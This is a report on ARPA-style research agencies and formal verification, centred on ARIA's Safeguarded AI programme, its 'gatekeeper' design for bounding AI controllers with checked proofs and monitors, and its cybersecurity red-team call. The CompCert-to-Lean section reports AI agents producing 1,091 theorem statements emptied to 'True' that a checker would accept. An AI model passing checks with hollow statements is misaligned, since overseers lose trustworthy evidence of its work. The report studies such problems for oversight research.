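### Why HSARPA is judged a weak copy

The Department of Homeland Security launched HSARPA to find technology that would fill gaps in the work of the department's agencies. It began with former DARPA program managers on staff and customers in the same department, but officials above it limited what it could do. In *A New Model for Philanthropy?* (Issues in Science and Technology), an MIT lecturer who co-wrote a book on the DARPA model argues that HSARPA "was never allowed to operate independently".

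This is an expert's judgment rather than a measured result, but it suggests that experienced managers and a nearby customer can't make up for a lack of independence.

HSARPA's purpose may also have held it back. Arati Prabhakar, who directed DARPA from 2012 to 2017, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee (*Financing and scaling UK science and technology*, 2025) that DARPA exists to pursue breakthroughs beyond what the army, navy and air force already know they need. An agency that fills gaps its customers have identified is more likely to be asked for small improvements.

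IARPA, which absorbed a research office the CIA had started in 1998, also has customers close by but has a better reputation. The MIT lecturer counts it among DARPA's successful clones. Outsiders can't easily check whether it has succeeded, because intelligence agencies rarely disclose which tools they use.

### What ARPA-E achieved without a customer

A National Academies committee called for a DARPA-like energy agency in 2007. Congress authorised ARPA-E the same year and first funded it in 2009. The agency adopted most of DARPA's methods, with about a tenth of DARPA's budget. It collects reviewers' scores, partly because clean energy is more politically vulnerable than defence, but its managers often choose projects with lower scores.

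ARPA-E has no equivalent of the armed forces as a customer. A new battery usually needs a lot of capital before anyone can sell it, and it then competes immediately with established suppliers. ARPA-E therefore has a "tech-to-market" team that helps every performer get its technology out of the laboratory.

In 2017 the National Academies found no sign that the agency was failing, although it was too young to have transformed the energy industry. Their main criticism was of its tech-to-market work, which they wanted the agency to "reconceptualize" because its projects needed very different kinds of help.

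Later evaluations found a similar imbalance between research and commercial use. Goldstein and Narayanamurti reported in 2018 that ARPA-E's awards produced patents at a higher rate than similar awards from the rest of the Department of Energy, and publications at the same rate or higher. Goldstein had worked as a consultant on the National Academies review, so the two assessments are not fully independent. A study of clean-energy startups in *Nature Energy* found that those funded by ARPA-E patented more than similar startups but had no clear advantage in business. The agency disputes the study's sample.

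These results suggest that good managers can improve research without ensuring that anyone will use it. Formal verification could face the same problem, because buyers are also slow to pay for what it produces.

### ARPA-H, SPRIND and Germany's cyber agency

ARPA-H is too new to judge by its results. Prabhakar told the Lords in June 2025 that it was on a great path "if it can survive". Its special reporting line protects it from the National Institutes of Health but not from the administration in office, which had dismissed its first director four months earlier.

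In health, governments have sometimes promised to buy the results of research when there was no other customer. DARPA paid for early work on mRNA vaccines, and during the pandemic the US government promised to buy hundreds of millions of doses from Pfizer and Moderna. A former Google executive, also writing in Issues in Science and Technology, proposes such promises as a model for agencies with no defence department to buy their results. A government could make a similar promise to buy verified medical devices or network equipment. But it would have to write the specification before the proof existed, or it might have to pay for a proof of something trivial.

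Germany founded SPRIND with less freedom than DARPA has. Ministries supervised it closely until a law passed in late 2023 gave it more control over its money and investments. SPRIND also relies heavily on competitions in which several teams pursue one goal and a jury decides who continues. These competitions spread the risk across rival ideas, as DARPA managers also try to do, but they give some of the manager's discretion to the jury.

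Germany has a separate agency for security research, Cyberagentur, which the defence and interior ministries set up in 2020. Besides DARPA and ARIA, it is the clearest example of a DARPA-style agency that funds formal verification. Its projects include work on LionsOS and on seL4 for multicore processors. Like DARPA, it serves ministries that could use secure software themselves.

Conventional research bodies have provided much of the other public money for verification, including funding for seL4 and CompCert. A research group therefore doesn't need an ARPA-style agency to start a large proof.

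### ARIA's freedom in law and in practice

Parliament gave ARIA unusual protection against pressure to be cautious. The *Advanced Research and Invention Agency Act 2022* lets it give particular weight to research with large potential benefits and a high risk of failure. Matt Clifford, ARIA's first chair, told the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee (*Work of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency*, 2025) that this helps ARIA in its dealings with the National Audit Office, which checks how public bodies spend money.

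The Act also lets ARIA fund work through grants, loans, prizes and investments in companies, so a verification program could give a university a grant to produce a proof and invest in a company that maintains the proof.

Under the Act, ministers can attach conditions to ARIA's funding, including repayment, and give the agency binding directions on national security. They can also dissolve it, but not until February 2032, ten years after the Act was passed.

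ARIA's financial freedom may matter more from day to day. The government approved a single business case for the whole agency, so ARIA doesn't need permission for each program. It draws money from its sponsoring department as needed. Gur told the House of Commons committee that these requests involve only the finance teams and no discussion of the research. DARPA has to describe its planned work to Congress every year, although it warns that the plans will change.

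ARIA is much smaller than DARPA. According to Times Higher Education's *Former Darpa official named new Aria chief executive* (2025), its initial five-year budget was £800 million, some of which it had not spent. The government has since promised at least £1 billion over the four years to 2030, or about £250 million a year, which is less than a tenth of DARPA's budget. ARIA can still compete for senior staff. Gur's pay package in 2024-25 was £455,000, more than two and a half times the prime minister's salary.

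While the bill was going through Parliament, MPs questioned ARIA's accountability, especially its exemption from the Freedom of Information Act, according to a House of Lords briefing. Gur told MPs in 2025 that ARIA did not treat the exemption as permission to work in secret. The agency publishes a draft of each program and asks for comments. For its program on cooling the climate, it also appointed outside experts who can see all the project information and criticise the work publicly at any time. They can't stop the program, because Gur believes committees with a veto make cautious decisions.

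Gur had credited much of ARIA's freedom to a good relationship with civil servants at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. In July 2026 the government announced that it would abolish that department, according to the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Machinery of government changes* (2026). ARIA now has to build that relationship again with officials at a new business and science department.

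In September Clifford resigned as chair of ARIA after taking a senior role at the AI company Anthropic. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons committee, had called holding both roles a "clear conflict of interest" in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). The science minister, McDonald (2026), wrote to Onwurah that Clifford would stay until 6 November under new safeguards, including a ban on partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. ARIA had to report every two weeks on how it used the safeguards. The reports let officials monitor its governance more closely but gave them no control over its choice of research.

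### Programme directors and opportunity spaces

ARIA calls its program managers programme directors and hires them in groups, on terms of three to five years. By late 2025 it had hired 16 in two groups. About three-quarters of the first group had mainly academic backgrounds, so ARIA looked for more people with business experience in the second. It told these recruits to explore at least one other idea before settling on the program they had arrived with.

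A programme director at ARIA first defines an opportunity space, a broad area that looks important but attracts too little research. The director then proposes a program with a specific goal within it. ARIA had opened 10 opportunity spaces by September 2025, and Gur expected it to need 12 to 20 in its first decade. Since an opportunity space is wider than any one program, a later program can take a different approach to the same problem.

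ARIA's directors have discretion over projects, although the chief executive approves major funding decisions. Gur described a case in which outside reviewers insisted on funding a famous scientist, while the director preferred a junior researcher's proposal because it fitted the program better. Directors rate their projects red, amber or green every quarter. One director decided within six months that two projects were not what they had seemed, and ARIA moved to close them.

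ARIA's programs normally last three to five years, like DARPA's. Allison Gardner, an MP on the Commons committee, objected that an ambitious project may only just have its equipment working after three years. Gur replied that one program was meant to take a large step, and that a second or third could follow. Clifford worried more about researchers depending on one funder, and said it would be "a failure" if nobody else wanted to continue the work after three to five years.

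By that standard, a verified kernel that still relied on ARIA for upkeep would count against the program that produced it, however good the proof was. The rule pushes directors to find follow-on funders early. It could also steer them away from proofs whose value takes longer to appear, as seL4's did.

Directors in a small field may also later want to work for the groups they have funded. ARIA bars them from funding anything in which they have a financial interest. In September 2025 it had no rule against directors leaving to join a funded organisation, but it was drafting a policy on departures.

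### Activation Partners and the House of Lords

Fisher became ARIA's chief executive in February 2026, having seen at DARPA how hard it was to get HACMS technology into use. In *100 days in* (2026), an interview ARIA published in May, Fisher said that every ARIA program eventually leaves its field, so its director has to ask "who comes onto the field next?" Each director now has to write and update an "impact maximisation plan" that covers who will take over the research, why they would want to, and how it could reach the public.

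In 2015, GAO recommended similar checks on DARPA's transition plans, but the Pentagon declined to order them. Such checks address a weakness, but a transition plan can't create a buyer for the technology.

ARIA also recruits Activation Partners, outside organisations that help its researchers turn their work into products and companies. Some are investors, while Amodo Design is an engineering firm. It helped a team that needed batteries for sensors in Greenland, producing three versions in three months. Fisher estimated that the team would otherwise have needed at least 18 months. Verification researchers could use similar help to turn research tools into software that ordinary programmers can install.

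On 8 September 2026 the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee questioned Fisher about these partners. Times Higher Education's *Aria chief executive defends US investment partnerships* (2026) reports that Lord Drayson, a former science minister, asked why most of them were based in the United States. He feared they would become "acquisition partners", who would help foreign investors profit from British research.

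Fisher replied that the partners had to open British operations and invest all the money in Britain. They also knew how to build companies from research. Fisher cared more about whether a company survived than where its investors came from. Fisher did not see foreign acquisition as a huge risk, and said that keeping companies in Britain was not ARIA's responsibility alone.

The condition on investment answers only part of Drayson's objection, because a company can grow in Britain and still sell itself to an American buyer. In verification, the main loss would probably be people, since much of the important code is open source and anyone can use it wherever the owner is based. A buyer that moved a few proof engineers abroad could take away much of the knowledge needed to maintain a proof.

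### Does an agency need a single customer?

In 2006 the economist David Mowery told Congress that DARPA's success depended on a clear mission and on having the military as its "single customer". Azoulay and colleagues disagree that it depended on a single customer, because DARPA still influences computers and microprocessors even though the military now buys only a small fraction of the world's supply. They conclude that a clear mission matters more.

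Former DARPA directors also doubt that the agency has a ready buyer. Prabhakar told the House of Lords committee that this idea was a "misperception", since it sometimes took enormous effort to get the Pentagon to adopt DARPA's major advances. The more radical a technology is, the harder it is for users to accept. Stefanie Tompkins, director from 2021 to 2025, added that military customers often actively don't want what DARPA is developing. The slow adoption of HACMS technology fits their account.

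But a likely user can help a program well before it buys anything. The armed forces have vehicles that researchers can protect, engineers who know how those vehicles fail, and enemies who make the threat credible. They can also share costs, as the Air Force is doing with the Reaper. DARPA's program managers know where to start looking for a partner, even one that may never buy the result.

ARIA has no such user. Gur described its mission as achieving scientific and technological breakthroughs that benefit everyone. This is broad enough to attract talented directors but gives little guidance on whose problem a program should solve. When ARIA's bill was before Parliament, the science minister, Amanda Solloway, defended this "open mission" but accepted that individual programs needed a clear research focus, according to Research Professional News. Each program director therefore has to define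 the clear mission that Azoulay and colleagues want and find the customer that Mowery wants.

ARIA has less direct contact than DARPA even with public customers. Clifford told MPs in 2025 that ARIA usually approached other parts of government through its sponsoring department, whereas DARPA's managers talk to military liaisons. A director who wanted to verify hospital equipment might have to persuade several bodies before finding one with a device to test and the money to maintain it.

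The comparison with microprocessors may also understate how serious the lack of a customer is for verification. Commercial buyers took over from the military as the main source of demand for chips because they could see that new chips were faster. They can't easily see that a proof makes software safer. A clear mission may be enough to produce a good proof, but somebody has to value the proof enough to keep it up to date.

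ARIA's lack of a single customer has some advantages. Tompkins said DARPA usually avoids projects in which a partner pays part of the cost from the start, because the partner then resists ending them. ARIA can stop a program without upsetting a powerful ministry. It can also look early for commercial users, such as the cloud companies that already run verified code. For ARIA, the best substitute for the armed forces may be an organization that would itself be harmed by a failure. A program director has to find one before the researchers decide what to prove, because the user's needs should determine the specification.

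## ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Safeguarded AI is ARIA's main programme on formal verification. It has a budget of £59 million and runs from mid-2024 to late 2027. David Dalrymple, a software engineer who co-invented the cryptocurrency Filecoin, designed it as programme director. In *Safeguarded AI* (2024), he proposed using powerful AI in critical systems only with a mathematical guarantee of safety that a machine can check.

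In less than two years ARIA cancelled one of the program's three parts, redirected another and changed the director, mainly because AI was improving faster than Dalrymple had expected. The program is therefore a good test of how an ARPA-style agency copes when the technology changes partway through a program.

Dalrymple started from a weakness in how companies test AI models. They ask a model a fixed set of questions or pay skilled people to provoke it into unsafe answers. These tests can reveal problems, but if they find none, the company still knows little about how the model would answer other questions, just as six weeks of failed attacks on a HACMS vehicle could not show that no attack existed. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible starting condition, with a stated limit on the probability of harm.

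The proposed safeguard was a "gatekeeper", which would let an AI system act only within limits that someone had specified and a machine had checked. While HACMS had produced proofs about software written by people, Safeguarded AI would need proofs about neural networks, which nobody writes line by line, and about the physical systems they control.

### A gatekeeper for the power grid

Balancing electricity grids was one of Dalrymple's suggested demonstrations. Britain's alternating current should cycle 50 times a second, or 50 hertz. The frequency falls when demand exceeds supply and rises when supply exceeds demand, and a large deviation can cause blackouts. Suppose a grid operator wants a neural network to charge and discharge large batteries so that the frequency stays within half a hertz of 50. The gatekeeper workflow would go roughly as follows:

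1. Engineers and an AI assistant write a mathematical model of the grid. It describes how the frequency responds to the batteries, and what disturbances can come from demand, the wind and power-station failures. The engineers audit the model, because every later step relies on it.
2. The operator and other people affected agree on a specification, such as a limit on the chance that the frequency will leave the permitted band within a year.
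3. An AI system trains the battery controller in a simulation based on the model.
4. Another AI system searches for a proof that the controller, running in the modelled grid, meets the specification. It writes the argument down as a certificate.
5. A small, trusted program checks the certificate. When a proof attempt fails, the tools look for a situation in which the controller breaks the limit, and training resumes with that situation included.
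6. The operator installs the controller together with a monitor and a simpler backup controller. The backup takes over if the grid stops behaving as the model predicts or if the proof doesn't cover the current situation.

A toy calculation shows what a certificate contains. Let x be the size of the deviation from 50 hertz. Suppose that, with the controller running, x after one second is at most 0.8 times its present value plus a disturbance of at most 0.08 hertz. If x is at most 0.5 now, it will be at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.08 = 0.48 a second later. It is then still inside the band, so the same argument applies to every later second.

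The certificate is the claim that x never exceeds 0.5, which is an invariant like those in the seL4 proof. The checker only has to confirm one inequality. The difficult part is proving that the neural network shrinks the deviation by a fifth for every possible reading, and an AI system can search for that proof without anyone having to trust the system.

Dalrymple wanted probabilities in the guarantee because real disturbances have no firm upper limit. A year has about 32 million seconds, so if the chance of a disturbance above 0.08 hertz is at most one in a billion in any second, the chance of leaving the band during a year is at most about 3 percent.

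All of this depends on the model being accurate. If disturbances of 0.12 hertz turn out to be common, the same sum gives 0.52, and the frequency can leave the band even though the proof contains no mistake. Similarly, a HACMS ground vehicle could hit obstacles because its designers had modelled its brakes badly. The monitor in the last step reduces this danger only if it detects the mismatch in time for the backup to act.

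### The objections Dalrymple set out to answer

Dalrymple acknowledged that most people considered quantitative guarantees for AI "either impossible or impracticable" and gave each of the program's three technical areas an objection to refute.

| Technical area in 2024 | Objection | Planned answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | Nobody can specify formally what it means to be safe in the real world | Software with which experts who are not mathematicians can model their own systems and write specifications |
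| Machine learning | Training an AI system that provably meets such a specification would not be economically competitive | A controller, tested in simulation, that has proven safety limits and outperforms uncertified ones |
| Applications | Nobody would use these systems, because the economy would adopt ordinary AI | An organisation that keeps one running in practice |

The objection about specifications is the most serious for the program's larger ambitions. Dalrymple dealt with it partly by choosing to target systems that scientists already understood, that were not too sensitive to small changes in their starting conditions, and that were difficult mainly because they had many parts. A power grid fits this description, but an AI assistant that advises millions of people doesn't, since nobody has equations for how its advice affects them. Success with a grid would have been valuable, but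 it would have been weak support for calling the gatekeeper a "universal solution".

The objection about adoption was familiar from HACMS, whose tools worked but attracted few military buyers. Dalrymple tried to address it early. After public feedback on the first version of the thesis, ARIA scheduled the applications call sooner so that the teams working on applications could tell the tool builders what users needed.

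Dalrymple also hoped the program would change international politics. If governments and companies believed the gatekeeper route would take less than 15 years and yield more than 5 percent of the value of unrestricted AI, they might agree to follow it. Dalrymple put the prevailing belief at 30 years and 3 percent, and thought a successful program could shift it to 13 years and 6 percent.

These figures come from a simplified game-theory model, and the hoped-for beliefs only just clear both thresholds. Even beyond the thresholds, the model describes a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating benefits only players who expect the others to cooperate too. A technical demonstration could therefore have made an agreement rational and still not have produced one.

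### What ARIA funded first

ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* lists 22 theory projects, most led from British universities. Together they were to define a language in which people, and later AI systems, could write models, specifications and certificates. Engineers describe different systems with different mathematics, such as differential equations for a power grid and Petri nets for a factory process. ARIA wanted one framework that could express and combine these kinds of mathematics. It expected the projects to produce a single document, about as long as a dissertation, that software teams would then use to build a working platform.

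ARIA managed this work loosely. Dalrymple expected researchers to change problems every quarter or even every month, and planned to judge them largely by how much they built on each other's results. This approach suits theory better than fixed milestones do, but it gives outsiders little to measure.

The first application projects began with user needs. The startup HASH interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of their processes. Nobuko Yoshida and Dave Parker led a project that used PRISM, an existing verification tool, to check AI systems that manage business processes (University of Oxford, 2025).

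In early 2025 ARIA offered £14.2 million to software developers for the platform and its user interface, according to Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*. ARIA also planned an £18 million award for machine learning.

### How ARIA cancelled the £18 million award

The machine-learning award would have gone to a single non-profit organisation. Dalrymple thought methods for producing powerful, certified AI systems could be dangerous in the wrong hands, so the winner needed strong security and an independent board as well as good researchers. ARIA said the programme's scientific director, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, would support the work.

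ARIA ran the competition in two phases. ARIA (2025) invited teams to apply for the first by 30 April. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* describes a £1 million budget for up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals. The second phase opened on 25 June 2025 to all teams, including those not funded in the first.

The call for that phase, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2025), gave applicants 14 weeks, until 1 October, to submit a proposal of 30 to 50 pages, with up to 40 on how the organisation would work. Applicants in effect had to design a new research institute, describing its legal structure, board, security and recruitment, preferably with letters from people who had agreed to join if the bid won. They also needed promises of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on ARIA's award.

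ARIA then stopped the competition. In *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), an ARIA interview published on 28 November, Dalrymple recalls telling Nora Ammann, the programme's technical specialist, and ARIA's chief technology officer that they would probably select no team. The technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple had not realised this was possible and quickly agreed. They called Ilan Gur, then ARIA's chief executive, who agreed on the call.

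Dalrymple recalled that the application deadline was near, which suggests ARIA made the decision around the start of October and explained it publicly some weeks later. It is unclear how many applicants had already submitted proposals.

The reason was the speed of general AI progress. Every leading model of the previous 12 months had been more capable than Dalrymple had expected, and the evaluator METR measured the same pattern over the last four or five models. Dalrymple therefore expected commercial models to acquire many of the skills that the £18 million was meant to develop. A small British non-profit starting in 2026 would have had two years to hire staff, secure computers and develop a capability those models did not already have.

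ARIA moved the money to the tools, adding £18 million, which was more than the £14.2 million it had offered platform developers earlier that year. ARIA also widened the developers' task beyond controllers for physical systems to include software, computer hardware and groups of AI agents.

The applicants bore much of the loss. Teams from the first phase had at least been paid for part of their work, but a team that entered in June could have spent three months recruiting researchers and persuading donors for nothing. Dalrymple didn't discuss these losses in the interview. If ARIA would have rejected everyone anyway, stopping early did spare applicants the interviews and a longer wait. But researchers may hesitate to put the same effort into another ARIA competition. The agency's next large call in the program limited proposals from development teams to five pages, which at least reduces the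 work they risk wasting.

ARIA could have made the decision with less wasted effort. It knew in June that general models might overtake the project, because its call that month asked applicants to measure what off-the-shelf tools could do and to predict how far ordinary AI progress would improve the results. It could have warned applicants that the award depended on this, or asked for short forecasts before full proposals. If it stopped without reading the proposals, it also gave up several independent forecasts of the AI progress it was trying to predict.

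### A new director and a narrower aim

ARIA had planned a second phase of work on applications, in which a few teams would build products for uses such as energy grids and clinical trials. It then dropped this phase to concentrate on cybersecurity, according to *Safeguarded AI*, the program's main web page. First-phase projects could run to their scheduled end, and ARIA considered extending a few that had made exceptional progress.

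ARIA gives another reason for changing the original plan, besides the speed of AI progress. That plan was to keep powerful AI inside a secure facility and release only narrow, verified products made with it. This made sense if developers might withhold their most dangerous models from the public, but ARIA concluded that events had shown otherwise. A gatekeeper for power grids would do little against attackers who already had capable models.

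Dalrymple then became a technical adviser, and Ammann took over as programme director. Ammann had helped to run the programme since before it began and had taken part in the conversation that ended the machine-learning competition. The programme therefore lost less knowledge than it would have in a handover to an outsider, and the handover let Ammann redesign it openly instead of inheriting a plan.

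Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, published in May 2026, sets out the programme's new design, which starts from a different problem. AI agents can now write software much faster than people can check it, so the programme aims to make checking faster too.

| | Dalrymple's plan of 2024 | Ammann's plan of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical areas | Tools, machine learning, applications | Tools, applications |
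| AI models used | Leading models that ARIA's own grantee would adapt | Whatever leading models are available |
| First applications | Physical systems such as grids and supply chains | Cybersecurity |
| Hoped-for wider effect | International agreement to use powerful AI only behind gatekeepers | A society that can better withstand attacks and accidents |

Ammann considers a timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely than it seemed in 2024. This removes the most ambitious part of the original argument. It also makes the program easier to judge, because verified network software can be useful even if no government changes its policy.

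The plan for the tools remains ambitious. Existing proof assistants store proofs as text files that people edit. Ammann wants a database in which many AI agents can work on their own copies of a large proof and merge the results. It would accept a theorem only with a valid proof, so every stored theorem would be true as long as the checker and its axioms were sound. If two agents' changes conflicted, the system would identify the condition that the combined changes violated. Ammann compares the ambition with that of the relational model of 1970, which most business databases still use.

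If AI agents write the proofs, people can spend their time on the specifications and assumptions, where the remaining errors are likely to be. Part of the programme's funding therefore goes to ways of reviewing them, such as showing an engineer an odd case that a specification allows. Other researchers are studying how the people affected by a system could agree on acceptable risks, and how a regulator could be sure that a proof applies to the product it is assessing.

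Ammann is still interested in physical systems. The program may return to energy, transport and medical devices as the tools improve, and might open another applications call in 2027. But unless ARIA extended the program, teams funded by that call would have only a few months to work before it ended.

### The cybersecurity call

ARIA published its cybersecurity call, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), on 20 May 2026. The call has a budget of £20 million, about a third of the whole program's, and cites how quickly AI now finds software flaws. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser over two weeks, and its Claude Mythos Preview found one in the security-focused operating system OpenBSD that had gone unnoticed for 27 years.

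The call invites three to six "blue teams" to build important security software and prove its key properties with the help of AI. Each would receive roughly £2.5 million to £3.5 million. A single red team would receive £2 million to £3 million to attack everything they build. No organisation can serve on both sides.

Work proceeds in eight-week sprints. A blue team spends six weeks building and verifying a component, the red team attacks it for one week, and in the last week the blue team studies the red team's report and agrees with ARIA on its next target.

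One suggested target is the control software for a private network based on WireGuard, a widely used encryption protocol. This software decides which devices may connect to which others. A proof would have to show that a device can learn about and reach a machine only if the organisation's policy allows it, and that this stays true when someone adds a device, changes a key or withdraws permission. The proof would assume that the encryption itself is secure, since other researchers have already verified parts of it.

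Another is SSH, the software administrators use to log in to remote servers. A team could begin with the code that reads incoming messages and handles logins, then move on to the code that runs several connections at once, and finally attempt a complete replacement server. Each stage would be useful by itself, like the steps in Boeing's helicopter retrofit.

The call names HACMS as evidence that formal methods can withstand determined attackers, but its own tests follow a different pattern.

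| | HACMS | ARIA's cybersecurity call |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Four and a half years | Up to 15 months |
| What the teams protect | The same few vehicles throughout | A new or extended target in each sprint |
| Time between deliveries | 18 months | 8 weeks |
| Length of each attack | Six weeks | One week |
| What attackers can see | Source code and design meetings | The blue teams' work throughout |
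| User inside the program | Boeing and the US Army's vehicle centre | None required |

Short sprints let ARIA raise its targets as AI improves, which DARPA could not easily have done with a helicopter. They also give a weak team little time to drift. But surviving a shorter attack is weaker evidence that a component is secure. A red team that needs six weeks on average to break into a component would fail in about 85 percent of one-week attacks, compared with 37 percent of six-week ones. This comparison slightly understates the chances of ARIA's red team, which can study the software while the blue team is building it and will use AI to look for flaws. But the red team will also have to attack several components in the same week.

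The HACMS red team first attacked the original vehicles, but ARIA's sprint cycle has no stage at which attackers first try an ordinary version of the same component. The call also doesn't provide for a team to build the same software without proofs. ARIA will judge whether AI has greatly expanded what each team can prove, a question that didn't arise in HACMS. Without a comparison, the answer will depend mostly on expert opinion.

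The schedule also assumes that AI will make proof work much faster. ARIA expects a blue team to have two to four people, so a six-week sprint provides at most 24 person-weeks, or a little under half a person-year. The seL4 team needed 11 person-years to prove its kernel correct, not counting general tools. A four-person blue team would have to work about 24 times as fast to finish a proof of that size in one sprint. Teams may spread a large goal over several sprints, but each sprint still has to end with something worth attacking.

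An ARIA award comes to between £2 million and £2.8 million a year over 15 months, whereas the organisations on the HACMS air team averaged $800,000. ARIA expects teams to spend up to £200,000 on computing in an average sprint. A team can fit at most eight sprints into 15 months, so it could spend £1.6 million on computing, about half of a typical award.

ARIA limits its claims to attacks that exploit the behaviour of code. It excludes attacks that rely on tricked employees, badly configured systems, compromised suppliers or physical side channels. ARIA estimates that the attacks it does cover account for 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cybercrime, so even a perfect set of components would not prevent most of the damage. Excluding bad configuration matters especially, because it was one of the weaknesses of the original HACMS helicopter.

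The call puts more emphasis on adoption than HACMS did at the start. ARIA will assess each team's plan for getting its software into use, introduce it to operators of critical infrastructure, and may add money for a component that is ready to deploy. Teams keep ownership of their software, but if they take no steps to use or sell it within 12 months of finishing, ARIA can transfer the commercial rights or require them to release the code. They must publish all specifications and proofs, so outsiders can check exactly what each team has proved. These contacts and rights still create weaker demand than an aircraft maker whose own engineers work in the program.

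### No announced winners by December 2026

ARIA planned to choose the first teams by 31 July and start work on 1 September, but in early December it had still not named them. It promised on its funding page, *Safeguarded AI*, to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months". There are therefore no public attack reports to compare with those from HACMS. Any teams that started on time without an announcement would have finished their first sprint in late October.

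ARIA is still looking for blue teams. By September only that track was open, which suggests that ARIA had found its red team or stopped looking for one. It now reviews applications every quarter, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* lists 31 October as one cut-off date. ARIA has said it may make no awards in some rounds.

A late start leaves a team much less time in a program this short. A team that starts in January 2027 will have time for five full sprints before the end of November, instead of eight. But rolling applications let ARIA wait for strong teams, and a team that starts later can use better AI models from its first day.

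### Flexibility, or a theory nobody tested?

The cancellation shows the flexibility that advocates of the ARPA model value. Dalrymple saw that the reason for an award had weakened, and three colleagues agreed to cancel it without asking a committee or a ministry. A conventional funder would have found it much harder to withdraw after publishing a call for £18 million. Dalrymple also had to admit that the original forecast was wrong, which is easier at an agency that treats changing direction as part of the job.

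Joshua Elliott made a similar choice at DARPA when language models overtook an older system. He could compare the two, whereas ARIA acted on a forecast, before the research it cancelled had produced any results to compare.

That forecast was better for some skills than for others. The machine-learning organisation was to work on four things: turning expert knowledge into formal models, reasoning consistently about those models, proving that a plan is safe, and training controllers that are easy to verify. Companies that sell AI for programming and science have strong reasons to improve the first three. They have less reason to work on controllers that give up some performance in exchange for provable limits on their behaviour. General models may also learn to do this research, but that was uncertain in 2025.

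Safeguarded AI has therefore left two of Dalrymple's three objections largely unanswered. It will probably not show whether a certified controller can compete with an ordinary one, or whether a grid operator would rely on a certified controller. This does not prove the sceptics right, because ARIA stopped the work for reasons unrelated to whether the gatekeeper was feasible.

ARIA did not abandon the theory itself. It left the contracts for the tools unchanged and gave that area more money. In September 2026, ARIA's *Funded projects* listed at least 11 of the 22 theory projects as active and at least seven as closed, though a closed project may have reached its planned end.

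The greater danger is that nobody will use the new theory before the program ends. The June 2025 schedule called for the theorists to deliver their full specification in September 2026 and the software teams to finish the platform in August or September 2027. The blue teams stop work at the end of November 2027. Unless they receive early versions, or ARIA has brought the schedule forward, they will have at most three months with the finished platform and will have to do most of their proofs with existing tools. Their success would then be good evidence for AI-assisted verification, but little evidence about whether the new mathematical language was worth building.

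This problem slowed Project Everest, whose researchers built a better proof system after they had already written most of their code in the old one. ARIA avoids some of the conflict by using separate teams, because the blue teams can work without waiting for the platform. As a result, however, the teams in its two technical areas may never properly test each other's work.

On balance, ARIA had good reasons to stop the £18 million award, though it should have seen the problem before asking for 50-page proposals. Dropping the physical applications is harder to assess. Cybersecurity was more urgent, and software gives faster feedback than a power grid. But HASH and the other first-phase teams had spent months learning what their users needed, and verification projects often lack that knowledge. A small second phase in one physical field would have let ARIA continue pursuing the original idea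 at modest cost.

### Who will maintain the tools after 2027?

When ARIA cancelled the award, the platform also lost its planned maintainer. Under the original schedule, the machine-learning organisation would have taken over maintenance of the platform's code in August or September 2027. It was also supposed to find long-term money from other funders, with the required £3.6 million as a first step.

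Ammann lists the upkeep of the tools among the program's open questions. Someone will have to maintain the code, write documentation, agree on standards and support a community of contributors. ARIA makes the tools open source by default, which allows anyone to take over this work but provides no funding for it. The platform will also be young when the program ends, about three and a half years after it began. Isabelle and Coq were about 20 years old when researchers used them for seL4 and CompCert.

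AI companies are one possible source of support. Dalrymple expects them to want the tools for training, because a proof checker is much harder for an AI model to cheat than ordinary tests. Any models they train on the platform will also become better at using it.

But a company could copy the open-source code into its own systems and maintain only the parts it needs for training. It would have little reason to maintain the features that a water company or grid operator relies on. Those users would probably need a foundation or support company like those that formed around seL4, and ARIA would have to help create it while the developers were still under contract.

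A later programme could also take over the tools. ARIA has moved Safeguarded AI into a different opportunity space, *Trust Everything, Everywhere*, which already contains another programme, Scaling Trust. The broader space makes a successor easier to justify, but it does not commit ARIA to funding one, and a new programme director could choose other tools.

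## Whether AI-written proofs resolve the mismatch

People wrote the large proofs of seL4, CompCert and Project Everest, with some help from solvers. AI agents can now write most of a large proof. *Agentic Proof-Oriented Programming*, a guide to F★, the language Everest used, dates the change to late 2025, when new models from Anthropic and OpenAI became able to write hundreds of thousands of lines of programs and proofs. If a proof that used to take years now takes weeks, it fits easily into a DARPA program, and the mismatch between the two timescales might disappear.

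### Moving CompCert to Lean

In *CompCert4Lean*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe how one expert and many AI agents moved the verified core of CompCert from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. The two proof assistants have different logics, libraries and commands, so the agents had to rebuild every proof. The Rocq original has 149,038 lines and the Lean version 391,963. Both have the same main theorem. CompCert's first version, less than a third as long as the current one, took about three person-years.

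The expert sent the agents 1,071 messages. Almost nine in ten dealt with organising the work, and only three messages proposed a technical solution. The recorded work used 83.5 billion tokens, mostly text that the models were rereading. Wang and colleagues don't give the cost in money.

The agents first translated the definitions and theorem statements and left most of the proofs for later. AI reviewers then compared the translated theorem statements with the Rocq originals and found that 1,091 of the translations were just "True". Lean would have accepted a proof of each one, because "True" is trivially provable. Reviewing and repairing the statements used 59 percent of all the tokens, more than twice as many as rebuilding the proofs.

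The opposite mistake, translating a theorem into a false statement, is easier to catch because a false statement can't be proved, whereas an empty one is easier to prove. One theorem about floating-point numbers lost two of its assumptions in translation, which made it false. The agents found a counterexample, and Lean confirmed it.

The port is better evidence about repairing and moving old proofs than about writing new ones, because new software has no earlier version to compare its specification with. There is also no proof that the Lean and Rocq versions mean the same thing. The team relied on reviews and tests instead. In one test, both compilers produced identical intermediate code at nine stages for each of 18,807 programs.

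### Proving Signal's compiled code secure

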